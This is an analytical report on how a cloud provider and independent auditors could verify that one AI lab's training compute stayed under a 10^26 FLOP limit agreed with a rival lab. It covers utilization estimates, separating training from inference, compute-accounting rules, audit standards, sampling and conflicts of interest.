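FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can perform in a second. For an H100, it is 9.89 × 10^14 in the 16-bit number format common in training. Utilization is the average share of that peak that the chips achieve. Chips fall short of their peak because they wait for data or for each other, and because some break down.

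A's 90 days contain 7,776,000 seconds. At full speed, its 30,000 chips would therefore perform 30,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 7,776,000, or about 2.3 × 10^26 operations. The total at more realistic speeds depends on the utilization:

| Utilization | Total operations | Within the limit of 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 7.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 40% | 9.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 45% | 1.04 × 10^26 | No |
| 100% | 2.3 × 10^26 | No |

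A reaches the limit at a utilization of about 43 percent, but the bill, for 64.8 million chip-hours, is the same in every row.

H could assume a typical utilization, which gives what Heim and colleagues call a "theoretical" estimate, or try to measure it, which gives an "empirical" one. The theoretical estimate needs only the billing data, and they recommend it mainly for setting an upper limit and for finding the few customers large enough to matter. An empirical estimate could use the chips' counters, the traffic to and from their memory, or their power consumption if H has first calibrated it for that type of chip. It can be much more precise, but it is still an upper bound on any one training run, because H can't know that every operation belonged to that run.

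The closer A came to the limit, the more precise the measurement has to be. Suppose H finds that A's utilization was 38 percent and is confident that the error is no more than 3 percentage points. The total is then between 0.81 and 0.95 × 10^26, so H can state that A stayed under the limit. If H finds 42 percent with the same margin of error, the total could be anywhere from 0.90 to 1.04 × 10^26, and H can't state that A stayed under the limit, even if it did. An honest lab that wants a clear result would have to stay well below the limit.

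The peak speed needs as much care as the utilization. Heim and colleagues wrote that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days to reach 10^26 operations at 34 percent utilization. With a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, the customer would need only about 38,000. Their number would be right for a chip with a peak of about 6.3 × 10^14. Heim and Egan's earlier estimate, 48,000 chips for 60 days at 40 percent, does fit the higher peak. If B relied on the figure of 60,000, it would conclude that A's 30,000 chips, running at 34 percent utilization, had done half of 10^26 operations, when they had done almost 80 percent.

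The peak also changes with the number format. Chips work faster with fewer bits per number, and labs can train partly in 8-bit formats. In a comment on the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public information, put the gain from 8-bit numbers at about a factor of two for older chips and 4.4 for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. If A trained entirely in 8-bit numbers at 40 percent of the higher peak, it would perform about 1.8 × 10^26 operations on the same 30,000 chips. H can't tell the format from the bill. A and B would also have to decide whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

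None of this covers work that A does elsewhere. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers record the speed of a customer's cluster as well as the total number of operations. At 40 percent utilization, A's chips perform about 10^24 operations a day and would need 98 days to reach the limit. Suppose A left H after 60 days with a partly trained model. H could truthfully report a total of 0.6 × 10^26 operations, but B could calculate from the daily rate that A needed only 38 more days on a similar cluster to reach the limit. B would then have reason to demand statements from A's other providers.

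### Telling training from inference

A's chips may also have spent part of the 90 days on inference, which means running finished models for customers. If H can show how much, it can subtract that from the total. At 45 percent utilization, A's total is 1.04 × 10^26 operations, so if H could show that at least 5 percent were inference, no more than 0.99 × 10^26 would be left for training. H therefore doesn't have to classify every job correctly, as long as it never mistakes training for inference. Without a measurement of utilization, H would have to start from the upper bound of 2.3 × 10^26 and show that about 57 percent was inference to bring the training total below 10^26.

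Large training runs used to be fairly easy to recognize. They need tens of thousands of chips with very fast connections, while inference can run on small groups of chips in different places. The chips in a training run regularly exchange results so that they all keep the same version of the model. This produces repeating bursts of traffic within the cluster, but little data enters or leaves it. Inference sends a steady stream of answers to many internet addresses and often slows at night. Heim and Egan thought that in 2023 providers would probably notice any run above 10^26 operations, because fewer than a dozen companies trained on that scale and a run would cost at least $350 million.

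Software could look for these patterns automatically. Heim and colleagues cite research on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains readings from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. A classifier trained on these readings reached 95 percent accuracy. Classifiers in other studies of large computing clusters were similarly accurate, some using only power consumption, which reveals little about a customer's secrets.

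The 95 percent figure is for identifying which of ten model architectures, or basic designs, a job used, not for separating training from inference. It is some evidence that readings from the chips contain useful information about a job, but B can't learn from it how often H would mistake a training run for something else.

Heim and colleagues give three more reasons for caution. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the software and data were probably more uniform than those of real customers. They also used only a few types and sizes of cluster. And an error rate of 5 percent may be too high when an error could lead to a false accusation.

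Suppose A ran 1,000 jobs at H, 10 of which were large training runs, and the software classified both kinds of job correctly 95 percent of the time. It would wrongly label about 50 of the other 990 jobs as large training runs. If its errors were independent, it would also have a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95^10) of missing at least one of the real ones. H could remove most of the false alarms by ignoring jobs too small to matter, and then ask A about the rest. But H would have no similar way to find the runs the software missed.

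The research also didn't include customers who were trying to fool the software. A customer could send meaningless data to thousands of outside addresses, pause its training at night, or break a large run into pieces that look like separate jobs. A lab that hoped to overtake its rivals might accept slower training. Heim and colleagues compare the problem to money laundering, in which criminals split a large payment into small ones so that the bank doesn't report it. No one seems to have published a test of a classifier on a frontier lab's cluster while the customer was trying to hide a run.

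Classification has probably become harder since 2024 because labs now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. The attempts are inference. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) classifies them as internal inference, along with safety tests and the coding agents used by a lab's own staff. H might notice that the answers never went to outside customers, but it would still struggle to tell reinforcement learning from A's engineers using a model to write code.

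Dean and Larsen propose that each lab log all its own jobs, recording the chip-hours, type of chip, user, model and data. For inference, the log would also record whether the results later went into training. AI systems and people would then classify the jobs. Dean and Larsen don't think this basic method could withstand the pressure to cheat that a real slowdown would create. They estimate that extra safeguards could hold the error to around 6 percent, but nobody has yet tested this on a lab that was trying to cheat.

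H can't produce such a log, but its records could help check one. If A's log accounts for 60 million chip-hours at H and H billed 64.8 million, A has 4.8 million to explain. Some of these would be idle time, which Dean and Larsen also want labs to estimate. Heim and colleagues similarly proposed that customers declare what they are doing and providers compare that with readings from the cluster. Such comparisons would catch jobs left out of a log more easily than jobs given false labels.

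### What counts as training a model

Even if a cloud provider could see everything a customer ran, it would still need to know which operations count toward training compute. Developers rarely train a model in one uninterrupted run. They experiment, abandon attempts, use older models to write training data for new ones, and continue training after the main run is over.

Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. It took up 90 to 99 percent of all training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act, according to *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI. Labs have since come to rely much more on reinforcement learning, model-generated synthetic data, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI warns that regulations often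 fail to account for these methods, though they can use a lot of compute and make a model much more capable.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI companies, published guidance on counting training compute in 2024. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) summarizes it as recommending that developers count only end-to-end training and leave out recomputation and discarded branches, meaning versions that didn't lead to the final model. Recomputation occurs because training software often throws away intermediate results to save memory and calculates them again later, so the chips perform more operations than the training strictly needs. If H's counters showed 1.2 × 10^26 operations and a quarter of them were repeats, A's total would be 0.9 × 10^26 under the Forum's rule.

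Casper and colleagues think this guidance would let developers leave out large parts of their work. They propose seven principles instead:

- Developers should count all the compute and money they spend on developing a model, including failed attempts and models they train only to teach another one.
- They may leave out open models and data that others have released for free.
- They may leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests.
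- They may use reasonable estimates where exact figures are not practical.
- They should write itemized reports that an auditor can check.
- Regulators should set separate thresholds for cost and compute.
- Regulators should update the thresholds and accounting rules regularly.

The main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported a direct development cost of less than $6 million for its V3 model. V3 had learned partly from another DeepSeek model, R1, whose cost wasn't included in that figure. If a limit applied only to the final model, a lab could use most of its compute to train the model it learns from and very little to train the final model itself.

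The principles have exceptions to prevent abuse. A developer might, for example, release a half-trained model, continue training it, and claim that the first half of the training was an open resource. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators count a developer's own open releases from about the last six months. They also admit that some cases have no clear answer. A lab's basic research may improve several models at once, and companies sometimes describe capability work as safety work.

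A narrow rule that leaves out failed runs has some advantages. B cares about how capable the final model is, and a failed run may have taught A almost nothing. The rule would also lead to fewer arguments about which experiment belonged to which model. But B would be taking a large risk if A could decide afterward which runs had "failed".

Suppose A achieved a utilization of 50 percent, so that its chips performed about 1.15 × 10^26 operations, and divided them as follows:

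| A's work at H | Operations (× 10^26) | Counting only the final model's own training | Counting under Casper and colleagues' principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the final model | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Generating synthetic data | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| An abandoned run | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Training the model to refuse criminal requests | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
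| Total | 1.15 | 0.85 | 1.10 |

A kept the agreement by the narrow count and broke it by the broad one. The EU's AI Act would give a number in between. As *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) explains, the Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which include models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Under the Act's preamble, the total includes compute for work meant to make a model more capable before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Adding the synthetic data to the narrow count would bring A's total to 0.95 × 10^26. The preamble doesn't mention abandoned runs, and whether they count would decide whether A kept the agreement.

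H could not work out any of these totals alone. It might recognize the pre-training and the abandoned run as two large training jobs, but it wouldn't know that one of them had failed. Generating the synthetic data would look like ordinary inference. H could confidently report only that A's chips performed a total of about 1.15 × 10^26 operations. Because that total is above the limit, H couldn't show that A had complied, even if the labs had agreed on the narrow count, under which A did comply.

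The easiest rule for H to check would therefore be a limit on the total computing A does with its chips. H wouldn't have to classify anything, and A would gain nothing by disguising training as inference. But A would have to stop serving customers when it reached the limit, which few companies would accept.

A limit on cost might also help, because H knows exactly what it charged. At the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, A's rental would cost $324 million. Cost could also reveal work that H's meters miss. If A buys synthetic data from another company, A has an invoice even though none of the computing appears in H's records. Casper and colleagues argue for having both kinds of threshold because a lab can lower its compute by paying people to write data, and lower its cost by having models write it.

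### How far off outside estimates have been

B could try to estimate A's compute from public information, without H. Researchers have made such estimates for years, but recent disclosures suggest that they can be far off. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many used considerably less. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Anthropic clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, as backslashN noted.

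Nesov guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit numbers for the first pre-training of its Opus 4 models. After Kaplan's article, he considered a total about four times smaller. He now suspects that Anthropic trained in 16-bit numbers, on about 25,000 H100s' worth of compute instead of 50,000. He had misjudged the quantities that H could help determine, such as the number of chips.

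Anthropic had previously contacted a writer to correct them about Claude Sonnet 3.7, saying that it was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced the writer's note about the exchange.

These corrections all concern one company, so they don't show that estimates for other labs are equally wrong. The first model Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, which would be too high if other labs also need less compute than outsiders think. Kaplan's statement also covers only "most" of the models. Nesov thinks it could be true even if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 FLOP.

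B would have to take Anthropic's word for all this, and Anthropic might want to appear more efficient than its rivals. But its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information could help competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese-language news report. He also said that since June the company had proposed lowering the regulatory threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, which he expected to affect Anthropic more than most others. This makes it less likely that the company is understating its compute to avoid regulation.

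If Kaplan is right, A and B have probably set their limit too high, because a lab could stay below 10^26 FLOP and still train a model that advances the frontier. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. A fixed limit on compute would then restrain labs less each year.

Labs could instead set limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested such limits in the proposal Kaplan was responding to. Each lab would commit not to pass them until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects improvements in algorithms, but H cannot measure it without access to A's model and data.

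A and B could also lower their limit to 10^25 FLOP, as Anthropic recommends for regulation, but this would make H's job much harder. A's rented chips could perform up to 23 times that many operations, and A would exceed the limit at a utilization of just over 4 percent. H could therefore show that A stayed under the limit only by showing that A used nearly all its chips for something other than training. A hidden run could also be smaller. At 40 percent utilization, A could reach 10^25 operations in 90 days with about 3,250 chips, or 0.65 percent of the 500,000 that H owns. To rule out a hidden run of that size, H would have to match more than 99.3 percent of its chip-hours to the right customers.

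## How would an audit of a compute statement be carried out?

H can count A's chips and estimate what they did, but an independent firm would have to test those figures before B had good reason to rely on them. The accounting profession has no standard for compute statements, so an auditor would probably work under the general international standard, ISAE 3000, or its US counterparts, and borrow techniques from ordinary financial audits.

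In this example, A rents its 30,000 chips at H for the 90 days from January 1 to March 31. H measures their utilization at 34 percent, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points, so it estimates that A performed between 0.72 × 10^26 and 0.85 × 10^26 operations. B wants the auditor to confirm this range and that A had no other chips at H.

### Agreeing on the criteria

A, B and H first have to agree on what to count. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors would get reasonably consistent results from them, so a promise to use "a moderate amount of compute" would fail. Criteria are complete if they leave out nothing that could reasonably affect the reader's decision. A rule that counted only the chips A rented in its own name would be incomplete because it would miss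 chips rented by its subsidiaries.

For this audit, the criteria might include these rules:

- A's chips are all the AI chips at H that A, a company it controls or anyone acting for it could run jobs on, whether or not H charged for them.
- A chip counts from the moment H makes it available until H takes it back, even if it is idle or broken.
- H calculates operations from the chip's 16-bit peak speed unless its readings show that A used a faster number format.
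- H reports operations as a range.
- An error is material if it could hide more than 2,500 chips.

B should help write these rules. Under ISAE 3000, an audit is more likely to have a rational purpose if its intended readers chose or helped choose the criteria. Under the standard, it is also desirable for readers to acknowledge that criteria written for a single audit suit their needs. B's involvement would also protect A and H, since B would find it harder to dispute the definitions after an unwelcome result.

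The criteria could remain private, as part of the labs' contract. The auditor's report would then have to warn that H's figures may not be suitable for any other purpose.

### What H and A would sign

H measures A's use against the criteria and signs an assertion, which might read:

> From January 1 to March 31, we made 30,000 H100-class chips available to A, for a total of 64.8 million chip-hours. We estimate that they performed between 0.72 and 0.85 × 10^26 operations. We made no other AI chips available to A.

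The last sentence is the hardest to support. Before signing, H would have to search its customer records for companies connected to A.

A should also sign a statement for the auditor. ISAE 3000 distinguishes between the party that measures something and the party responsible for it, and allows the auditor to request written confirmation from either. H measures the compute, but A decides which companies rent chips on its behalf, so the auditor could ask A for a signed list of those companies and compare it with company registers and H's payment records. A might dishonestly leave a company off the list, but one of its managers would then have to sign a false document. A would also have to permit H to share the information with B.

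If H refuses to make an assertion, the auditor could measure A's use directly. The AICPA's *SSAE No. 21, Direct Examination Engagements* (2020) created this option for US auditors. It would probably help B very little, because the auditor would still depend on H's meters and staff and would still have to ask H to accept responsibility in writing for the subject matter, as CPA Academy explains.

### An opinion or a list of findings

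US standards offer several kinds of engagement, each with its own section number, and the international standards have close equivalents:

| Engagement | US standard | International standard | What B would learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | AT-C 205 | ISAE 3000, reasonable assurance | The auditor's opinion on whether H's statement is correct |
| Review | AT-C 210 | ISAE 3000, limited assurance | Whether the auditor noticed anything that suggests a material error |
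| Agreed-upon procedures | AT-C 215 | ISRS 4400 | What the auditor did and found, without an opinion |

After an examination, the auditor might write that H's statement about A is correct in all material respects. A review takes less work and relies mostly on asking questions and looking for odd figures. With agreed-upon procedures, the auditor might report that it compared 100 of H's records with the corresponding bills and that two did not match. B would then have to decide whether two mismatches were a problem.

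Agreed-upon procedures could still be useful for a trial. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *More flexibility for agreed-upon procedures* (2020), the auditor may now help develop the procedures during the work, so the labs could start before they knew exactly which tests they needed. They could then use the first quarter's results to write better criteria.

The same flexibility means that B could receive a report on tests it would have rejected as too weak. In the article's example, a landlord hires an accountant to check a building's maintenance costs and sends the report to the tenants. The older US standard required the tenants to agree in advance that the checks were sufficient, but the current one doesn't. The PCAOB's *AT Section 201* keeps the older approach, in which the named readers take responsibility for whether the procedures are sufficient and only they may use the report.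 A and B could write this requirement into their own agreement.

For regular use, an examination would suit B better because B can't see most of the evidence and needs a conclusion from someone who has. An examination provides the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's accounts, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026).

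The IAASB allows separate conclusions on different parts of a statement, so the auditor of H's statement could give reasonable assurance about A's chip-hours and only limited assurance about the operations. But H could not use its own failure to produce some records as a reason to switch from an examination to a review.

### Counting the chips

The auditor needs a list of H's chips from a source other than the ledger showing which customer used them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared compute into accounting for all use of known data centers and making sure that there are no hidden ones. An audit of H would mainly cover the known data centers, though H's purchases could also reveal one it had not listed.

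Suppose the previous audit counted 440,000 chips. Suppliers confirm they have delivered 68,000 more since then, and H has disposal records for 6,000, so H should now have 502,000. If the auditor can find only 500,000, H must explain what happened to the other 2,000, which may be in a warehouse or on their way to a repair shop. The auditor should get confirmations from every supplier, because H may buy chips inside servers made by other companies. The first audit has no earlier count to start from, so the auditor would have to go back through all of H's purchases.

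The auditor then visits the data centers and compares serial numbers in two directions. Looking for chips that match entries on H's list can reveal entries for chips that don't exist. The auditor also checks whether chips in the building are on the list, which matters more to B because it can reveal chips that H left off.

Auditors could also check electricity records, because a server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts. If H hid 25,000 chips in a building that it described as empty, they could draw about 30 megawatts, which would be obvious from the building's electricity bill. It would be much harder to notice 30 megawatts among the more than 600 that all of H's chips could draw, since demand also rises and falls with customers' work. Baker and colleagues propose using power sensors to check whether declared jobs add up to the expected total, but they list predicting a job's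 power use as an unsolved problem.

### Matching the chips to customers

H's 500,000 chips provide 1,080 million chip-hours in 90 days. The auditor adds up the chip-hours in H's bills, its records of which customer had which chips, and its records of internal use and repairs. The result might look like this:

| Use of H's chips | Chip-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| A's known accounts | 64.8 |
| Other customers | 610.0 |
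| H's own models | 330.0 |
| Repairs, tests and spare chips | 64.4 |
| Unexplained | 10.8 |
| Total | 1,080.0 |

The unexplained chip-hours are 1 percent of the total, equal to 5,000 chips running for 90 days. The auditor would ask H to account for them, but would also have to test the other rows, because A could be renting more chips through a company listed among the other customers. A could also have access to the chips H uses for its own models, perhaps through a joint research project.

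At 37 percent utilization, the top of H's range, A would need about 5,100 more chips to reach the limit. The auditor could therefore check who controls and pays for every account with more than 1,000 chips. A would need at least six smaller accounts to exceed the limit, and H's network records might show that they were being used together.

Ordinary records can omit details that an auditor needs. The University of Chicago's *Value Delivered* page estimates what it would have cost to rent the computing that one of the university's clusters provides. The cluster's log records that a job used a GPU, the usual type of AI chip, but not which model. If H's log had the same gap, the auditor could not convert chip-hours into operations from the log alone, because an H100 has about three times the peak speed of its predecessor, the A100. The auditor would have to match each machine in the log with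 its serial number in the inventory.

### What sampling would miss

Suppose 3 percent of H's allocation records, which show who had which chips and when, are false. If the auditor picks 100 at random, the chance of picking at least one false record is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 percent. To recognize that a record is false, the auditor needs evidence from outside the allocation records, such as written confirmation from the customer named in the record.

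If the false 3 percent of records cover only a few chips each, they may be harmless, but a single false record could conceal 10,000 chips. The auditor should therefore make each record's chance of selection proportional to its chip-hours, so that a record covering 10,000 chips for a month is ten times as likely to be sampled as one covering 1,000 chips for the same period.

Neither method can find chips that are missing from the ledger, even if the auditor inspects every record. A random sample of the chips in H's buildings is much more likely to find them:

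| Chips missing from the ledger | Chance that 100 random chips include one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 (5%) | 99.4% | About 60 |
| 5,000 (1%) | 63% | About 300 |
| 500 (0.1%) | 10% | About 3,000 |

These chances apply only if the auditor chooses chips from all of H's buildings. An auditor who checked a hundred chips in a hall that H's staff had picked would learn little about the other halls.

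### How large an error matters

Under ISAE 3000, the auditor has to judge which errors are material, meaning that they would matter to the readers. The standard doesn't set a fixed percentage. Suppose H's auditor treats errors below 5 percent of H's chips as immaterial. Up to 25,000 chips could then go unexplained, and at 34 percent utilization they could perform about 6.5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If A had used them, its total would be far over the limit, but the auditor could still have given H a clean opinion.

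The table adds the operations that unexplained chips could have performed to the 7.8 × 10^25 from A's known chips, with utilization at 34 percent for both:

| Materiality level | Unexplained chips | Operations they could perform | A's possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25,000 | 6.5 × 10^25 | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| 2% | 10,000 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 0.92 × 10^26 |
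| 0.5% | 2,500 | 0.7 × 10^25 | 0.85 × 10^26 |

The level should therefore depend on how close A is to the limit, not on the size of H. The labs in this example chose 2,500 chips, or 0.5 percent. Even if A had used that many extra chips and all its chips ran at 37 percent, its total would be about 0.92 × 10^26. If A rented more chips or used them more efficiently, B would need a stricter level.

The auditor would also have to add up small errors. Five mistakes of 600 chips each are individually below the materiality level, but they total 3,000 chips. For this reason, IAASB suggests planning the tests around an amount smaller than the materiality level. Under the standard, auditors should also consider whether someone made an error on purpose. A typing mistake that misplaces 100 chips might not matter, but B would want to know if an employee at H had deliberately assigned 100 of A's chips to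 another customer.

### How auditors check greenhouse-gas figures

Auditors already check quantities that nobody has measured directly. For example, a trucking company can calculate its carbon dioxide emissions by multiplying the amount of diesel it bought by about 2.7 kilograms per liter, so a million liters produce about 2,700 tonnes. The auditor can check the fuel invoices, confirm that the company used the right factor for diesel, repeat the multiplication and look for trucks that the company left out.

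H's calculation has the same form, with chip-hours in place of liters and the number of operations per chip-hour in place of the emission factor. The auditor can test the chip-hours much as it would test fuel purchases. The conversion is more difficult because A can change its utilization from one job to the next, whereas a liter of diesel produces nearly the same amount of carbon dioxide in any truck.

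Greenhouse-gas audits also offer a precedent for setting materiality thresholds. In the EU's carbon market, the threshold is usually 5 percent of reported emissions, but 2 percent for sites that emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year. An error of the same percentage is a much larger quantity at a large site, and a compute scheme has the same reason to be stricter with large providers.

A 2 percent error usually has milder consequences in a carbon market, where a company that underreports its emissions by 2 percent pays for about 2 percent too few permits. Under A and B's agreement, an error of that size could make a violation look like compliance.

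Companies can also choose how much assurance to buy on emissions. *AUP Engagements Offer More Flexibility*, a page by the accounting firm Weaver, lists greenhouse-gas statements as a possible subject for agreed-upon procedures. The AICPA has also proposed new standards for examinations and reviews of sustainability information. Both suggest that accountants can adapt their methods to a new subject, but an opinion on emissions rarely has to convince a rival that suspects cheating.

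### What B would receive

If the auditor found no serious problems, B would receive H's assertion and a report along these lines:

> We examined H's statement about A's use of its AI chips from January 1 to March 31. In our opinion, the statement is correct in all material respects under the criteria that A, B and H agreed on. We treated an error as material if it could hide more than 2,500 chips. The number of operations is an estimate, and the true number could be anywhere in the range that H gives. This report is only for A, B and H.

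The report would also need a summary of the auditor's work, so that B could see, for instance, whether the auditor had visited all the data centers. Most of the evidence would stay with the auditor:

| Subject | What B would receive | What only the auditor would see |
|---|---|---|
| A's chips | Their number, type and total chip-hours | Their serial numbers and locations |
| A's work | The estimated range of operations | Readings from individual jobs |
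| Other customers | The total of unexplained chip-hours | Names, contracts and bills |
| The tests | A summary of the methods and any serious problems | The records and chips in the sample |

If A objects to telling B how many chips it rents, H could state only that A stayed below 10^26 operations at H, and the auditor could give an opinion on that claim. B could then no longer repeat the calculation or add up A's operations at different providers. A lead auditor could do the addition instead, using figures from all the providers, and tell B only whether the total was below the limit. ISAE 3000 lets an auditor use another auditor's work after checking that it is adequate.

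The result would be different if H never explained the 10.8 million chip-hours in the earlier table. They amount to 5,000 chips, which is twice the materiality level, so the auditor might give a qualified opinion:

> H could not show us who used 10.8 million chip-hours, which is what 5,000 chips provide in 90 days. We do not know whether A used any of them. In our opinion, H's statement is correct in all material respects, except for the possible effects of this problem.

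B could then calculate that if A had used all the unexplained chip-hours and its chips ran at 37 percent utilization, A would have performed 0.996 × 10^26 operations, just below the limit. Slightly higher utilization on the extra chips would have put A over it. B should therefore not treat this report as confirmation that A kept the agreement.

If the auditor found that A had used the extra chips, H's statement would be materially wrong, and the auditor would have to explain the error in a qualified or adverse opinion.

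New evidence may also appear after the auditor signs the report. If an employee of H revealed a secret account in June, ISAE 3000 would require the auditor to respond appropriately. But the auditor has no duty to keep testing after that, so A and B should agree on who would investigate.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

An audit of H could not show what share of A's compute went to research. VCAD, which Lifland proposed in November 2026, would get that information from A, and Lifland argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development, including plans that don't mention compute, needs it. For example, a lab might promise to wait before letting its own staff use a new model. Auditors would then need to check that none of the lab's chips, including any it hadn't disclosed, were running that model.

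Dean and Larsen divide the process into four steps, beginning with the log of all of A's jobs. For a research job, the log would include links to any other jobs or AI agents it started. For a job that serves a customer, it would include the conversation, unless the customer has an agreement that A will not store its data.

A then converts its chip use into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent chip-hours, and classifies the jobs. Any work that makes models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also makes them safer. This strict rule makes it harder for A to relabel its research as safety work, though Dean and Larsen admit that many cases are hard to classify.

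The third step is a disclosure, perhaps every two weeks. Their examples show how a lab's use might look with and without a slowdown:

| Use of compute | Without a slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with results that also feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
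| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The disclosure would also give an estimated error rate, list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that A did not count as capabilities research. Projects that used more compute would be more likely to be sampled.

Suppose A mislabeled 2 percent of the compute in this group, and the auditor would recognize any mislabeled project in the sample. For one disclosure, a sample of 30 would have a 45 percent chance (1 − 0.98^30) of including at least one mislabeled project. If A mislabeled the same share each time, six disclosures with separate samples would have a 97 percent chance. Regular samples could therefore catch persistent cheating even if each sample was small. However, A might describe a project so favorably that the auditor didn't recognize it as mislabeled.

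In the fourth step, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen also want false disclosures to have legal consequences. They suggest starting with the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later moving to financial disclosures or another channel with real liability. They expect the legal risk to make a lab's chief executive and board check the figures more carefully. Lifland thinks public disclosure is desirable but not essential, so A and B could share the results only with each other if publication were the main obstacle.

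Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They published the proposal quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

### Checking A's disclosure against H's statement

If A left jobs out of its log, an auditor could use H's records to check whether the missing compute might have been enough to break a cap on research. Suppose A has 100,000 chips, all comparable to H100s, and 30,000 are at H. Over two weeks, the 100,000 chips provide 33.6 million chip-hours, including 10.08 million at H. A's log shows only 9 million at H, and A reports that 15 percent of its total logged compute went to capabilities research.

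H's statement would show that 1.08 million chip-hours were missing from the log. If A had used all of them for capabilities research, the real share would be 17.7 percent, above a 15 percent cap. The auditor could ask A to explain the difference before approving the disclosure.

H could also help check the chips that A reports as idle. If A said that 7 percent of its chips at H were idle, but nearly all of them were drawing close to full power, the auditor would have good reason to doubt the disclosure.

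Dean and Larsen are especially worried about two ways to cheat: using compute outside the log and misclassifying capabilities research. They recommend that each disclosure include an explicit denial of both. H's records would be little help in catching misclassified research, so the auditor would also need access to A's code and staff.

The 6 percent error that Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could achieve would be small enough for some agreements but not others. If it meant that A could misreport up to 6 percent of its total compute, a lab that reported using 15 percent for capabilities research might actually be using 21 percent. B could still distinguish this from the 66 percent that the lab in Dean and Larsen's example uses when there is no slowdown.

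The same error could be too large for checking a limit on training runs. For a lab with 100,000 chips, 6 percent is 6,000 chips, which could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at 34 percent utilization. For a lab with a million chips, it is 60,000 chips, which could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in the same time, enough to hide a training run above A and B's limit.

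## Who could audit a hyperscaler that builds its own models?

An audit of H's statement would help B only if the auditor were willing to report that H was wrong. Under the usual arrangement, H would choose and pay the auditor. H would also have a strong interest in the result, because it sells compute to A, may own part of A, and builds models that compete with A's.

### How H's interests could bias a statement

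As a seller, H has a reason to understate A's use, because A might rent fewer chips if a bad report forced it to stop training. Long contracts weaken this incentive for a while. Anthropic, for example, owes Amazon and Google minimum payments even if it objects to a compute statement, but it could switch providers when the contracts end. If A pays by the hour, H also has a smaller incentive to overstate A's use, because it earns more when its meters count too many hours.

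If H owns a stake in A, it has another reason to protect A. Suppose H owns 10 percent of A, A is worth $500 billion, and news that A had broken the agreement would reduce A's value by 5 percent. H's stake would lose $2.5 billion in value, almost eight times the $324 million that A's 90-day rental would cost at $5 per chip-hour.

As a competitor, H could gain from either a false reassurance or a false accusation. A false accusation would be more tempting if A were well ahead of H and the agreement punished violations heavily.

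H's incentives would change again if it joined the agreement. In the earlier example, H spent 330 million chip-hours on its own models. At 34 percent utilization, that is about 4 × 10^26 operations, enough for several training runs at the limit. If one of H's runs exceeded the limit, H could hide the excess by recording some of those chip-hours as a customer's, perhaps A's.

The greatest risk to B is a statement that understates A's compute use, and H has an incentive to understate it, both as a seller and as a part-owner. The auditor should therefore focus mainly on finding compute that H left out.

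### What Google, Microsoft and Amazon own and build

The three largest American cloud companies are all in roughly H's position:

| Company | Investments in AI labs | Its own models | Auditor of its accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 | Gemini | Ernst & Young |
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI in October 2025; up to $5 billion promised to Anthropic a month later | MAI | Deloitte |
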